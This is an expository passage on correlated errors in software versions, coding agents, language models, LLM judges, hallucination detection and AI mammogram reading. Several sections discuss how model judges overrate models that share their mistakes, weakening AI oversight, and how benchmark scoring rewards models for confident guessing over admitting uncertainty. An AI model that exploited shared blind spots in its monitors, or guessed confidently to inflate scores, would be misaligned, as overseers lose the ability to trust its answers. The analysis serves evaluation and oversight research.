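Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so E[θ]² is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another, and it is positive unless every input is equally hard. Real inputs vary in difficulty, so even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

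Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, that each program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input (θ = 0.5), and that no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 5% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 2.5% of all inputs. That is ten times the 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

A majority vote among three such programs is no better than one program. On a hard input, the chance that at least two of the three fail is one half, the same as for a single program, so the vote also fails on 5% of all inputs, instead of the 0.7% that independence predicts. If programs failed on the hard inputs with probability 0.8, voting would raise the failure rate from 8% to about 9%. If they instead failed with probability 0.1 on half of all inputs, voting would cut the rate from 5% to 1.4%. Voting helps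 only on inputs that most teams get right, and it makes failure more likely on those that most get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee therefore gave a condition for when several versions are better than one.

Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. If θA(*x*) and θB(*x*) are the chances of failure on input *x* under methods A and B, the joint failure rate is

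E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example, suppose that method B also produces programs that fail half the time on 10% of inputs. If these are a different 10%, a program made by A and a program made by B never fail together. If half of the hard inputs are the same, the joint failure rate is 1.25%, five times the rate under independence. The overlap must fall to a tenth for the joint rate to match the 0.25% expected under independence.

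An organisation can't infer these overlaps from the methods' names, and the formulas describe only average pairs. In *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, Popov and Strigini (1998) addressed the more practical problem of predicting the reliability of a specific pair. Pairs varied widely in Knight and Leveson's experiment. One California program failed 260 times but never on the same input as any of the nine from Virginia, so someone who knew this could have chosen an excellent pair.

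Testing cannot establish whether very reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion runs, and confirming this would take more than ten billion tests. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability, and that the informal arguments for the assumption are too weak to make it an axiom.

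### Programs written by coding agents

N-version programming was expensive when people had to write every version. Coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them write, run and correct code, make extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original specification and had 23 models, running in five agent systems, each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

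Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 under independence. This excess is smaller than the tenfold one of 1986, but that doesn't show that the failures were less correlated, because the figure again counts an input once however many programs fail on it. The paper's counts of matching pairs imply that 16 of the 21 programs with any failures failed on exactly the same inputs, even though different agents had written them in three different languages. In 1986, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input.

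Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The programs then reported that the points didn't fit when they did. A person might well make this error, like the misunderstandings of 1986, and a reviewer who knew some geometry could recognise it, but a majority vote among three programs can't correct it when two of them have made it.

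Ron and colleagues also simulated voting for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. One very bad program strongly affected the average failure counts. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting is useful against such a program because a user may not know in advance which program is bad. But voting did little to prevent failures from the shared mistake. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, the same number on which at least two Rust programs failed together, and the Rust programs' only faults were in the two circle conditions.

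None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so any one of them alone would have matched the best group. Someone who could run a million tests against a trusted reference would know this and not need to vote. Voting is more useful to someone who can't tell the good programs from the bad, but that person also can't tell whether most of the programs share a fault.

Voting helped only modestly on a wider range of problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For pairs of the remaining programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests, for instance, the expected number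 is 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

Some tests are harder than others, so by Eckhardt and Lee's argument even programs with no common origin would fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary inputs and edge cases separately to reduce this effect, but they could not remove it. Joint failures are equally harmful to voting whether they come from a common origin or a hard test.

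Majority voting raised reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (The 0.88 is puzzling, because the paper counts a program as reliable if it passes every test, but by its own totals only about two-thirds of the retained programs did.) The gain from five programs was 44% of what it would have been if they had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, it was only 24%, which suggests that the cheaper practice of asking one model repeatedly will help less. Switching models made failures more different, switching programming languages had a smaller effect, and rewording the request had almost none.

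Yet groups from a single model were more reliable in absolute terms, at 0.94 compared with 0.91 for mixed groups of five, probably because the strongest models supplied a large share of the usable programs. A buyer who mixes models for diversity could therefore end up with a worse system than one who uses only the best model. Most of the models in this study were small or already dated, and the team chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for them, so the exact percentages may not carry over to today's strongest models.

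### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions show whether two models that are both wrong are wrong in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using answers from two leaderboards and a hiring task of their own. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both were wrong. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed in 42% of such cases, compared with 13% for random choice.

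Models should agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting. A class of students would probably do so too. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more on their errors, as expected. But some apparently unrelated models also made almost identical errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, yet the two chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who used both would hardly ever have got an independent second opinion.

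More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that the programs of stronger models failed in ways less like those of other models. These results may be compatible, because Kim and colleagues asked whether two models that were both wrong gave the same answer, while Nogueira and colleagues asked whether two programs failed on the same tests.

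In the hiring task, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. An applicant whom one firm wrongly turns down can normally try another. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly assigned model, around 20% got no interview. Any competent recruiter would presumably have turned some of these people down as unsuitable. But if the models make the same mistake about an applicant, applying to more firms won't correct it.

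### Models as judges of other models

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, because there are too many for people to read. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it is grading will mark them as correct. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by using each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it gave them credit for mistakes it shared. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

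Using a judge from another company doesn't remove the problem if the two models make similar mistakes. To measure how alike two models are, Goel and colleagues start from how often their answers agree and then subtract the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Without that step, any two very accurate models would look similar, simply because both are usually right. Their measure, which they call CAPA, is

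κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Take two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and in a third of those 4% they would happen to pick the same wrong option. The expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Zero means that they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means that they always agree. (In full, the measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also distinguishes a near-tie from a confident choice.)

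Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. In the multiple-choice version, however, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Accuracy explains part of the overall pattern, because capable judges resemble capable models. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score was weaker but still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

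All nine judges were open-weight models that newer ones have since overtaken, and they had no reference solutions. Judging is easier with a reference solution, although Mao and colleagues' machine graders had one and still marked students' answers badly. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge for each model it marks, using questions with known answers. That would expose the bias, but people would first have to establish the right answers to a sample of questions, which is part of the work the judge was meant to save.

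### How much a group of models can gain

A system can also try to pick the best model for each question, or let models debate and then choose one of their answers, instead of counting votes. Chen (2026), in *CO · FAILURE*, pointed out that no method of choosing among the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions, where β is the share that every model in the group gets wrong, because those questions have no right answer to choose from.

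Measures of similarity between pairs of models cannot reveal β. Consider three models, A, B and C, on two tests of four questions each:

| Question | Models that fail on the first test | Models that fail on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

On both tests, each model fails two questions and each pair of models has one failure in common, so every pairwise statistic is the same. But β is 0 on the first test and 25% on the second, so a perfect chooser would get all four questions right on the first test and three on the second. A majority vote can do better on the second test. If the models that fail a question all give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong on three questions in the first test and one in the second. A low β leaves room for improvement, but only a system that can identify which model to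 trust on each question can use it.

Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers. In the original results, every model seemed to get the same 17 of 330 questions from the mathematics test MATH-500 wrong. An audit published in September 2026 traced all 17 to evaluation errors, which reduced the count to zero. Sixteen were grading defects, such as a reference answer with units or an "x=" that no response could match, and one was a truncated answer. The best single model was right 98.8% of the time, so always picking a correct answer from among the 67 models could have added only 1.2 percentage points on these questions. Because the sample is small, Chen cannot rule out a gain of up to 4.8 points.

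The other corrected results are similar. In several further tests of mathematics, science and programming, there was no question that all the models got wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test, all the models got one question of 124 wrong, and blind raters judged that question ambiguous. But few organisations would run 67 models at once, and removing models from the group can raise β but not lower it. On multiple-choice questions, a group that large will also nearly always contain a model that picks the right option by luck.

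Most of the trouble with the 17 questions came from the single answer key, not from the blind spot that all the models seemed to share. Faulty keys could also explain part of the finding that better models have more similar errors. Suppose 3% of a test's keys are wrong. These keys would account for few of the marked errors of a weak model that is really mistaken on 40% of questions, but about half of those of a strong model that is really mistaken on only 3%. Two strong models will agree on the wrongly keyed questions because both are right. Measured agreement on "errors" would then rise with accuracy even if the real mistakes had nothing in common. Finding out how much this matters would require an audit of the questions that Kim and Goel used.

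*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reported that all 37 models in the study got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, and sometimes gave the same answer. Some of these may be errors in the benchmark's answer key rather than mistakes the models share, and somebody has to read the questions to find out.

### Stopping when the answers differ

A system can also compare answers without working out which is right. Knight and Leveson describe two examples from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. This works well where there is a safe state to fall back on, but both programs could still make the same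 mistake.

When language models disagree, the fallback would usually be a person. Suppose that two models each get 80% of questions right, that both are wrong on 10% of questions, and that in 60% of those cases they choose the same wrong option, as on the HELM leaderboard. They agree on 76% of questions, and about 8% of the agreed answers are wrong. That is well below one model's 20% error rate, but a person has to handle the other 24% of questions. If the models' errors were unrelated, only about 2% of the agreed answers would be wrong. An organisation that assumed independence would expect only about a quarter as many undetected errors as it actually gets.

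### An imperfect machine as an extra layer

Correlated errors make an extra check less valuable, but not necessarily worthless. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) objects to testing machines as if they worked alone. LabSafety Bench, which tests whether models recognise laboratory hazards, concluded that current models are unsafe for laboratory use because none could identify more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that a hazard gets past a person and a machine only if both miss it. A person who catches 80% of hazards misses 20%. If a machine that catches 70% also checks, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. A tired person who catches only half would gain more, with misses falling from 50% to 15%.

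The multiplication assumes that the person's misses and the machine's are independent. Radpour defends this by arguing that machines don't get tired or grow used to danger, but that only addresses human lapses of attention, not hazards that are hard for everyone to recognise. With the same two accuracies, the pair could miss between none and 20% of the hazards. If the machine misses 60% of what the person misses, for example, the pair misses 12%, which is twice Radpour's figure but still well below the 20% the person misses alone. As long as the person works as carefully as before and acts on the warnings, an extra layer can't increase the number of missed hazards.

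People may work less carefully once they have the machine, though, and Radpour acknowledges that over-reliance on it is the most dangerous case. If the errors were independent, the person's own detection rate could fall from 80% to 33% before the pair did worse than the person used to do alone. If the errors are correlated, so that the machine misses 60% of what the person misses, the rate could fall only to 67%. A laboratory that dropped the human check would do worse than the person did alone, since the machine misses 30% and the person missed 20%.

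Radpour also treats false alarms as a minor nuisance compared with missed hazards. That is true of a single false alarm, but people who hear many may start to ignore every alarm, and then the machine no longer adds a layer of protection.

Some direct evidence suggests that pairs can do better. Radpour cites a clinical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% after doctors began using AI support. To predict the effect elsewhere, Radpour recommends measuring how often people and machines miss the same hazards and how often people act on the machine's warnings. Testers would have to give people and machines the same cases, and also observe how people perform when they can see the machine's advice.

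## Asking one model the same question many times

The repeated questioning that Schneier and Sanders proposed works better on a language model than on a person, because a user can ask the model the same question in separate conversations, each with no trace of the others, and see whether the answers agree. An employee would remember her first answer and repeat it, so her later answers would reveal little about how sure she had been.

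Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. Any one of these answers could have looked like a learned fact, but the disagreement among them shows that the model was guessing.

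### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this comparison into a measurement. They wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers the software uses to pick its words. One model, asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. The method has three steps:

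1. Put the question to the model several times (ten in the main tests), with enough randomness that the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are one answer to a question about the capital of France. Farquhar and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5, make these judgements.
3. Compute H = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each group of answers. If the model's probabilities are not available, *p* is simply the share of the answers that fall into the group.

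If ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the three terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, and H is about 1.03 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

The second step distinguishes the method from ordinary entropy. If a model names Paris in ten differently worded sentences, a measure that compares wording finds a lot of variation, while semantic entropy is 0. But the grouping can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 in some answers and just 1998 in another, the program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as a likely error.

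Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and simple arithmetic. They scored the method by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would have lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Ordinary entropy scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. A classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers also scored 0.69, and it did worse when the new questions came from a different source than its training examples. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is a practical advantage because an institution often can't predict what people will ask.

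With a score of 0.79, the method still puts about one in five such pairs in the wrong order. The test included some consistent wrong answers, which the method was never meant to find, so Farquhar and colleagues regard the score as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors.

Longer texts need more work, because a model asked to write the same paragraph again may mention different facts without being uncertain about any of them. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and put each question to GPT-4 three more times. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

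### Results with newer models

The models in those tests are now several generations old. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a much simpler version on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood. If not, the model gave no answer. The published scores imply these results:

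| Model | Wrong, asked once | Wrong, asked twice | Right, asked once | Right, asked twice | No answer, asked once | No answer, asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% | 7% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% | 33% | 46% |

Repeating the question once removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, along with some right ones. It removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers, probably because that model had already declined a third of the questions when asked once and so held back many of its weakest guesses. Even after the check, between 13% and 37% of the answers the models still gave were wrong.

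Not all of these remaining errors were systematic, because two arbitrary answers can agree by chance. If a model's answers split 50%, 30% and 20% among three meanings, two answers will match 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). Repeating the question more times would expose more such cases, but an institution that rejected an answer whenever one repetition in ten disagreed would also reject many more correct answers.

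Repetition is less informative inside long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false or unsupported claims by four small Qwen3 models, and compared the first claim in each run of consecutive errors with the claims that followed it. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858), but their average entropy was 28–34% lower. A model builds each sentence on the text before it. For example, once it has named the wrong university for someone's degree, it may go on to name a wrong professor with little variation between samples, because that professor really did teach there.

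To explain this, Chakrabarti compares the model with a stronger one. Let δ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a possible next token, minus the logarithm of the probability that the stronger model gives it. Averaged over the tokens the model might choose, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

Only the first part depends on the model's own entropy. Nobody can work out the second part, the spread of the disagreement, from the model's output alone. After an unsupported claim began, the model's entropy halved within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Reducing the spread artificially cut later unsupported claims by 35–74%, but this required running a stronger model alongside, and a user of the strongest model has no stronger one to run.

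This is a single-author preprint, and its average entropies don't show how many errors a given alarm threshold would miss. Still, it suggests an easy precaution. When the method flags a claim in a long document, a reviewer should also check the sentences that follow it, even if they aren't flagged.

### Errors that stay the same

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that repeating a question does not catch systematic errors, such as a common misconception that a model has learned from its training data. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) cites later work in which models gave wrong answers with high certainty although they demonstrably had the right knowledge.

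The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues helps to explain which errors vary between answers and which recur. Nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday from a general pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen the date has little basis for choosing a day. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Such guesses tend to vary when the model is asked again. But a model learns a false belief repeated on thousands of web pages as thoroughly as it learns a truth, so it tends to give the same wrong answer each time.

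A model can give varying answers to the same question and be wrong every time. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time, but the correct answer is 1. An even split between the two answers would give an entropy of 0.69, which might be high enough to flag them as unreliable, but a user who took the most common answer would be wrong however many times she asked.

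It is therefore easy to read too much into low entropy. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, describes it as "suggesting factual grounding". *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", on the basis that answers that agree are more trustworthy. That is true on average, but a model that has learned an outdated dose will repeat it consistently and pass the check every time. The section on court filings describes a lawyer who relied on three rounds of machine review.

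Rewording the question should catch some errors that exact repetition misses. The model mentioned earlier that failed on "Add 3913 and 92" might fail the same way ten times, but a user who typed the sum as an equation could get a different answer and notice the conflict. Farquhar and colleagues varied only the random numbers, and suggested rephrasing as an extension that would work like cross-examination. But a model will repeat a misconception under most rewordings, and Nogueira and colleagues found that rewording a programming request did almost nothing to make the resulting programs fail on different tests. Rewording may also change the question's meaning slightly, in which case two different answers can both be right.

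Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and grouping them takes more. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions probes that take less computing because they estimate semantic entropy without repeated answers. It also notes that a model's internal state can carry signs of whether an answer is correct even when the text is overconfident, much as the word probabilities did in the *CogBattery* tests. Such signs might help with some errors that repetition misses.

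### Rewarding "I don't know"

It would be simpler if models admitted when they were guessing. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that the usual scoring rules discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers select and adjust models to do well on these tests, so they end up favouring models that guess.

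Their 2026 article compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on the same set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model scored slightly higher for accuracy, but it answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. A customer who looked only at accuracy would have picked o4-mini, the worse model for most purposes.

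Human raters can push in the same direction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers, an old practice in school examinations. If a test-taker should answer only when more than *t* confident, the penalty for an error should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* = 0.75, an error loses 3 points. Someone who is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, more than the 0 for declining. Someone who is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline. They extend this practice by stating the rule in the question itself, so that a model can adapt to the penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies a related idea in training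 to get models to reason about their own uncertainty.

In the 2026 experiment, asking twice lowered the accuracy of all four models under ordinary scoring, which gave developers a reason not to adopt it. When the question included the scoring rule, asking twice raised every model's score. The models also declined to answer more often as the stated reward for declining rose, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero when asked once, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

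OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. A model could avoid the birthday errors this way, but it's not clear that it could avoid the misconceptions, because a model that assigns a high probability to a false answer will give it whatever the penalty for being wrong. Penalties and repeated questioning both depend on the model being uncertain when it is wrong.

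### A test that counted silent errors

If a system answers "I don't know", an institution can pass the case to a person, but a confident wrong answer goes through without review. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) therefore counted silent errors separately from total errors. Its test used 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance. For each appeal, a system had to overturn the refusal, uphold it, split the decision or send the case back because of a procedural defect.

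Seck's own system, Cognitive Core, divides the work into typed steps, such as retrieving evidence and checking rules. One step raises objections to the provisional decision, and another can judge whether they have merit. This also asks a model twice, but the second request is for objections. A final step determines whether the decision can take effect, possibly with a later spot check, or must wait for a person. The two baselines were prompts that gave a model the same documents and asked for a decision, one in a single call and the other in two.

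Seck reports no silent errors for Cognitive Core, against 5 and 6 for the baselines. In the paper's case-by-case results, Cognitive Core made 2 wrong decisions, both held for human review. The baselines made 6 and 7, one more each than in the paper's totals, which leave out a case that both baselines got wrong.

The result is weak evidence for the system. Seck designed it, ran the test and chose the cases to expose the failures it was built to prevent. The baselines, as described, had no way to refer a case to a person, so all their errors had to be silent. Cognitive Core held 7 of the 11 cases for mandatory review, including 5 it had decided correctly. Holding 7 cases at random would have caught both of its errors 38% of the time. Only four decisions went through without mandatory review. All four were right, but by the usual 95% standard this is compatible with an error rate of up to about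 53% among such decisions.

Of the baselines' 13 wrong decisions, 11 overturned a refusal that should have stood at least in part or gone back to the insurer. In one case, both baselines recognised that the patient didn't meet the criteria but overturned the refusal anyway. Seck calls this tendency an "approval prior" and found that neutral instructions did not remove it. The test did not include repeated questioning, but a model whose errors lean so heavily one way might well make the same error all ten times if asked the same question ten times.

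### What a limit on silent errors costs

Despite the small test, the measure is useful. Suppose one system gets 3 decisions in 100 wrong and flags none of them, while another gets 10 wrong but holds 30 cases for review, including all 10. The first is more accurate, but an institution that tolerates at most one silent error per 100 cases would have to choose the second. A supplier who wanted the contract would then have a reason to build systems that flag doubtful cases. Procurement would thus change incentives in the way Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to.

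A system could meet a limit on silent errors simply by holding every case for a person. Seck acknowledges this, and the sensible response is to report the share of cases held alongside the silent errors. If Gemini 3 Pro answered 1,000 questions like those in the 2026 experiment, asking twice would cut the wrong answers that went out from about 280 to about 90, but raise the number of questions sent to people from about 10 to about 300. Roughly 100 of those 300 would have gone out with a correct answer if the model had been asked only once. Whether asking twice is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does.

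Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, *h* the harm if nobody does, and *c* the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *h* > *c*

If a review costs $20, an undetected error costs $400 and reviewers catch every error, the institution should hold any decision with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the threshold rises to 10%. The share they catch, *d*, also tends to fall as the institution sends them more cases, and a wrong decision that a tired reviewer approves isn't counted as a silent error. The cost of a review, *c*, should also include delay, because a patient whose appeal is in a queue is also waiting for treatment.

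Finally, somebody has to estimate how common undetected errors are by redoing a random sample of released decisions, preferably without seeing the machine's answers. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of released decisions are wrong, an institution would have to check about 300 of them and find no errors.

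## A machine as second reader of mammograms

Breast-screening programmes can later discover many errors that nobody noticed at the time. If readers pass a woman's X-rays as normal and she develops cancer before her next appointment, researchers can re-examine the images to see whether a person or a program could have caught it. This makes screening a good place to study what happens when a machine replaces one of two human readers. The programs involved recognise patterns in images and are not language models.

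### Double reading and arbitration

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 to have one every three years. Two trained readers look at each woman's images and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Some NHS centres send only disagreements to arbitration, and others send every proposed recall.

The second reader catches some cancers that the first one misses, but also raises false alarms. Arbitrators must remove the false alarms without dismissing the cancers. Reading and arbitration are both hard because cancer is rare. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes readers working through hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

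Cancers that screening doesn't find turn up later, either between screenings, usually because the woman has symptoms (interval cancers), or at the following screening (next-round cancers). Neither kind is necessarily a reader's mistake, because the tumour may have been invisible at the time or not yet there. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists review the screening images of 119 women with interval cancers. Even knowing the outcome, the radiologists saw nothing abnormal in the images of 82 of the women.

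### Replacing the second reader

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old images and records from 50,000 women at two NHS centres in London. They excluded 4,398 women, nearly all because Google's software couldn't process their images (it can't handle breast implants, for example). For each of the remaining 45,602, they paired the first reader's original decision once with the second reader's original decision and once with the software's decision.

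Earlier studies had mostly simulated arbitrators' decisions. Warren and colleagues instead recruited 22 accredited readers, who arbitrated 8,732 cases. The readers worked in pairs under each centre's rules. They saw the current images, any from the previous screening, and the first reader's notes. They also saw either the second reader's notes or the boxes that the program had drawn around suspicious areas. Their decisions had no effect on the women's care.

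Within 39 months of screening, 723 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. The table shows the share of these women whom each process would have recalled. Before arbitration, a recall by either reader counts.

| | Two humans, before arbitration | Human and AI, before arbitration | Two humans, after arbitration | Human and AI, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
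| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (sensitivity) | 55.7% | 65.4% | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer not recalled (specificity) | 91.3% | 88.2% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The final sensitivities are as low as about 50% only because they count cancers that came to light up to three years later. The 100% in the first row is true by definition, because these are the cancers that the original readers and arbitrators found. The new arbitrators dismissed 26 of them, so a different pair of experts can easily reach a different decision on the same images.

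The human–AI pairs flagged 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, compared with 51 for the human pairs. Arbitrators rejected most of both groups' flags, but a larger share of those from the human–AI pairs. They upheld 31 of the human–AI pairs' flags (25%) and 21 of the human pairs' (about 41%).

Nine of the ten extra cancers came from the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. That centre recalled women without arbitration if both the first reader and the program flagged them, while arbitrators at the other centre could still dismiss such cases. That may explain the difference, though with such small numbers it could also be chance.

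Overall, the process with AI was no worse than the one with two humans. It found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 7.6 for two humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its sensitivity and specificity were both well within the study's margin of five percentage points.

The main gain was in labour. First and second readings fell by half, or by 46% counting the excluded women, who would still need two human readers. But the program disagreed with the first reader more often than a human second reader did, so arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283 overall and from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at this centre and by 44% at the other. On that assumption, however, their published counts give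 savings of only 33% and 34%.

A companion study shows how much the results depend on using real arbitrators. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same program on images from five NHS screening services. When they simulated replacing the second reader with the program, cancer detection rose by 17.7%, according to the abstract. In Warren's study, where people made the final decisions, it rose by less than 3%. The two studies covered different sets of women, so not all of the gap is due to the arbitrators, but a hospital that bought the software would probably see a smaller gain than the simulation did.

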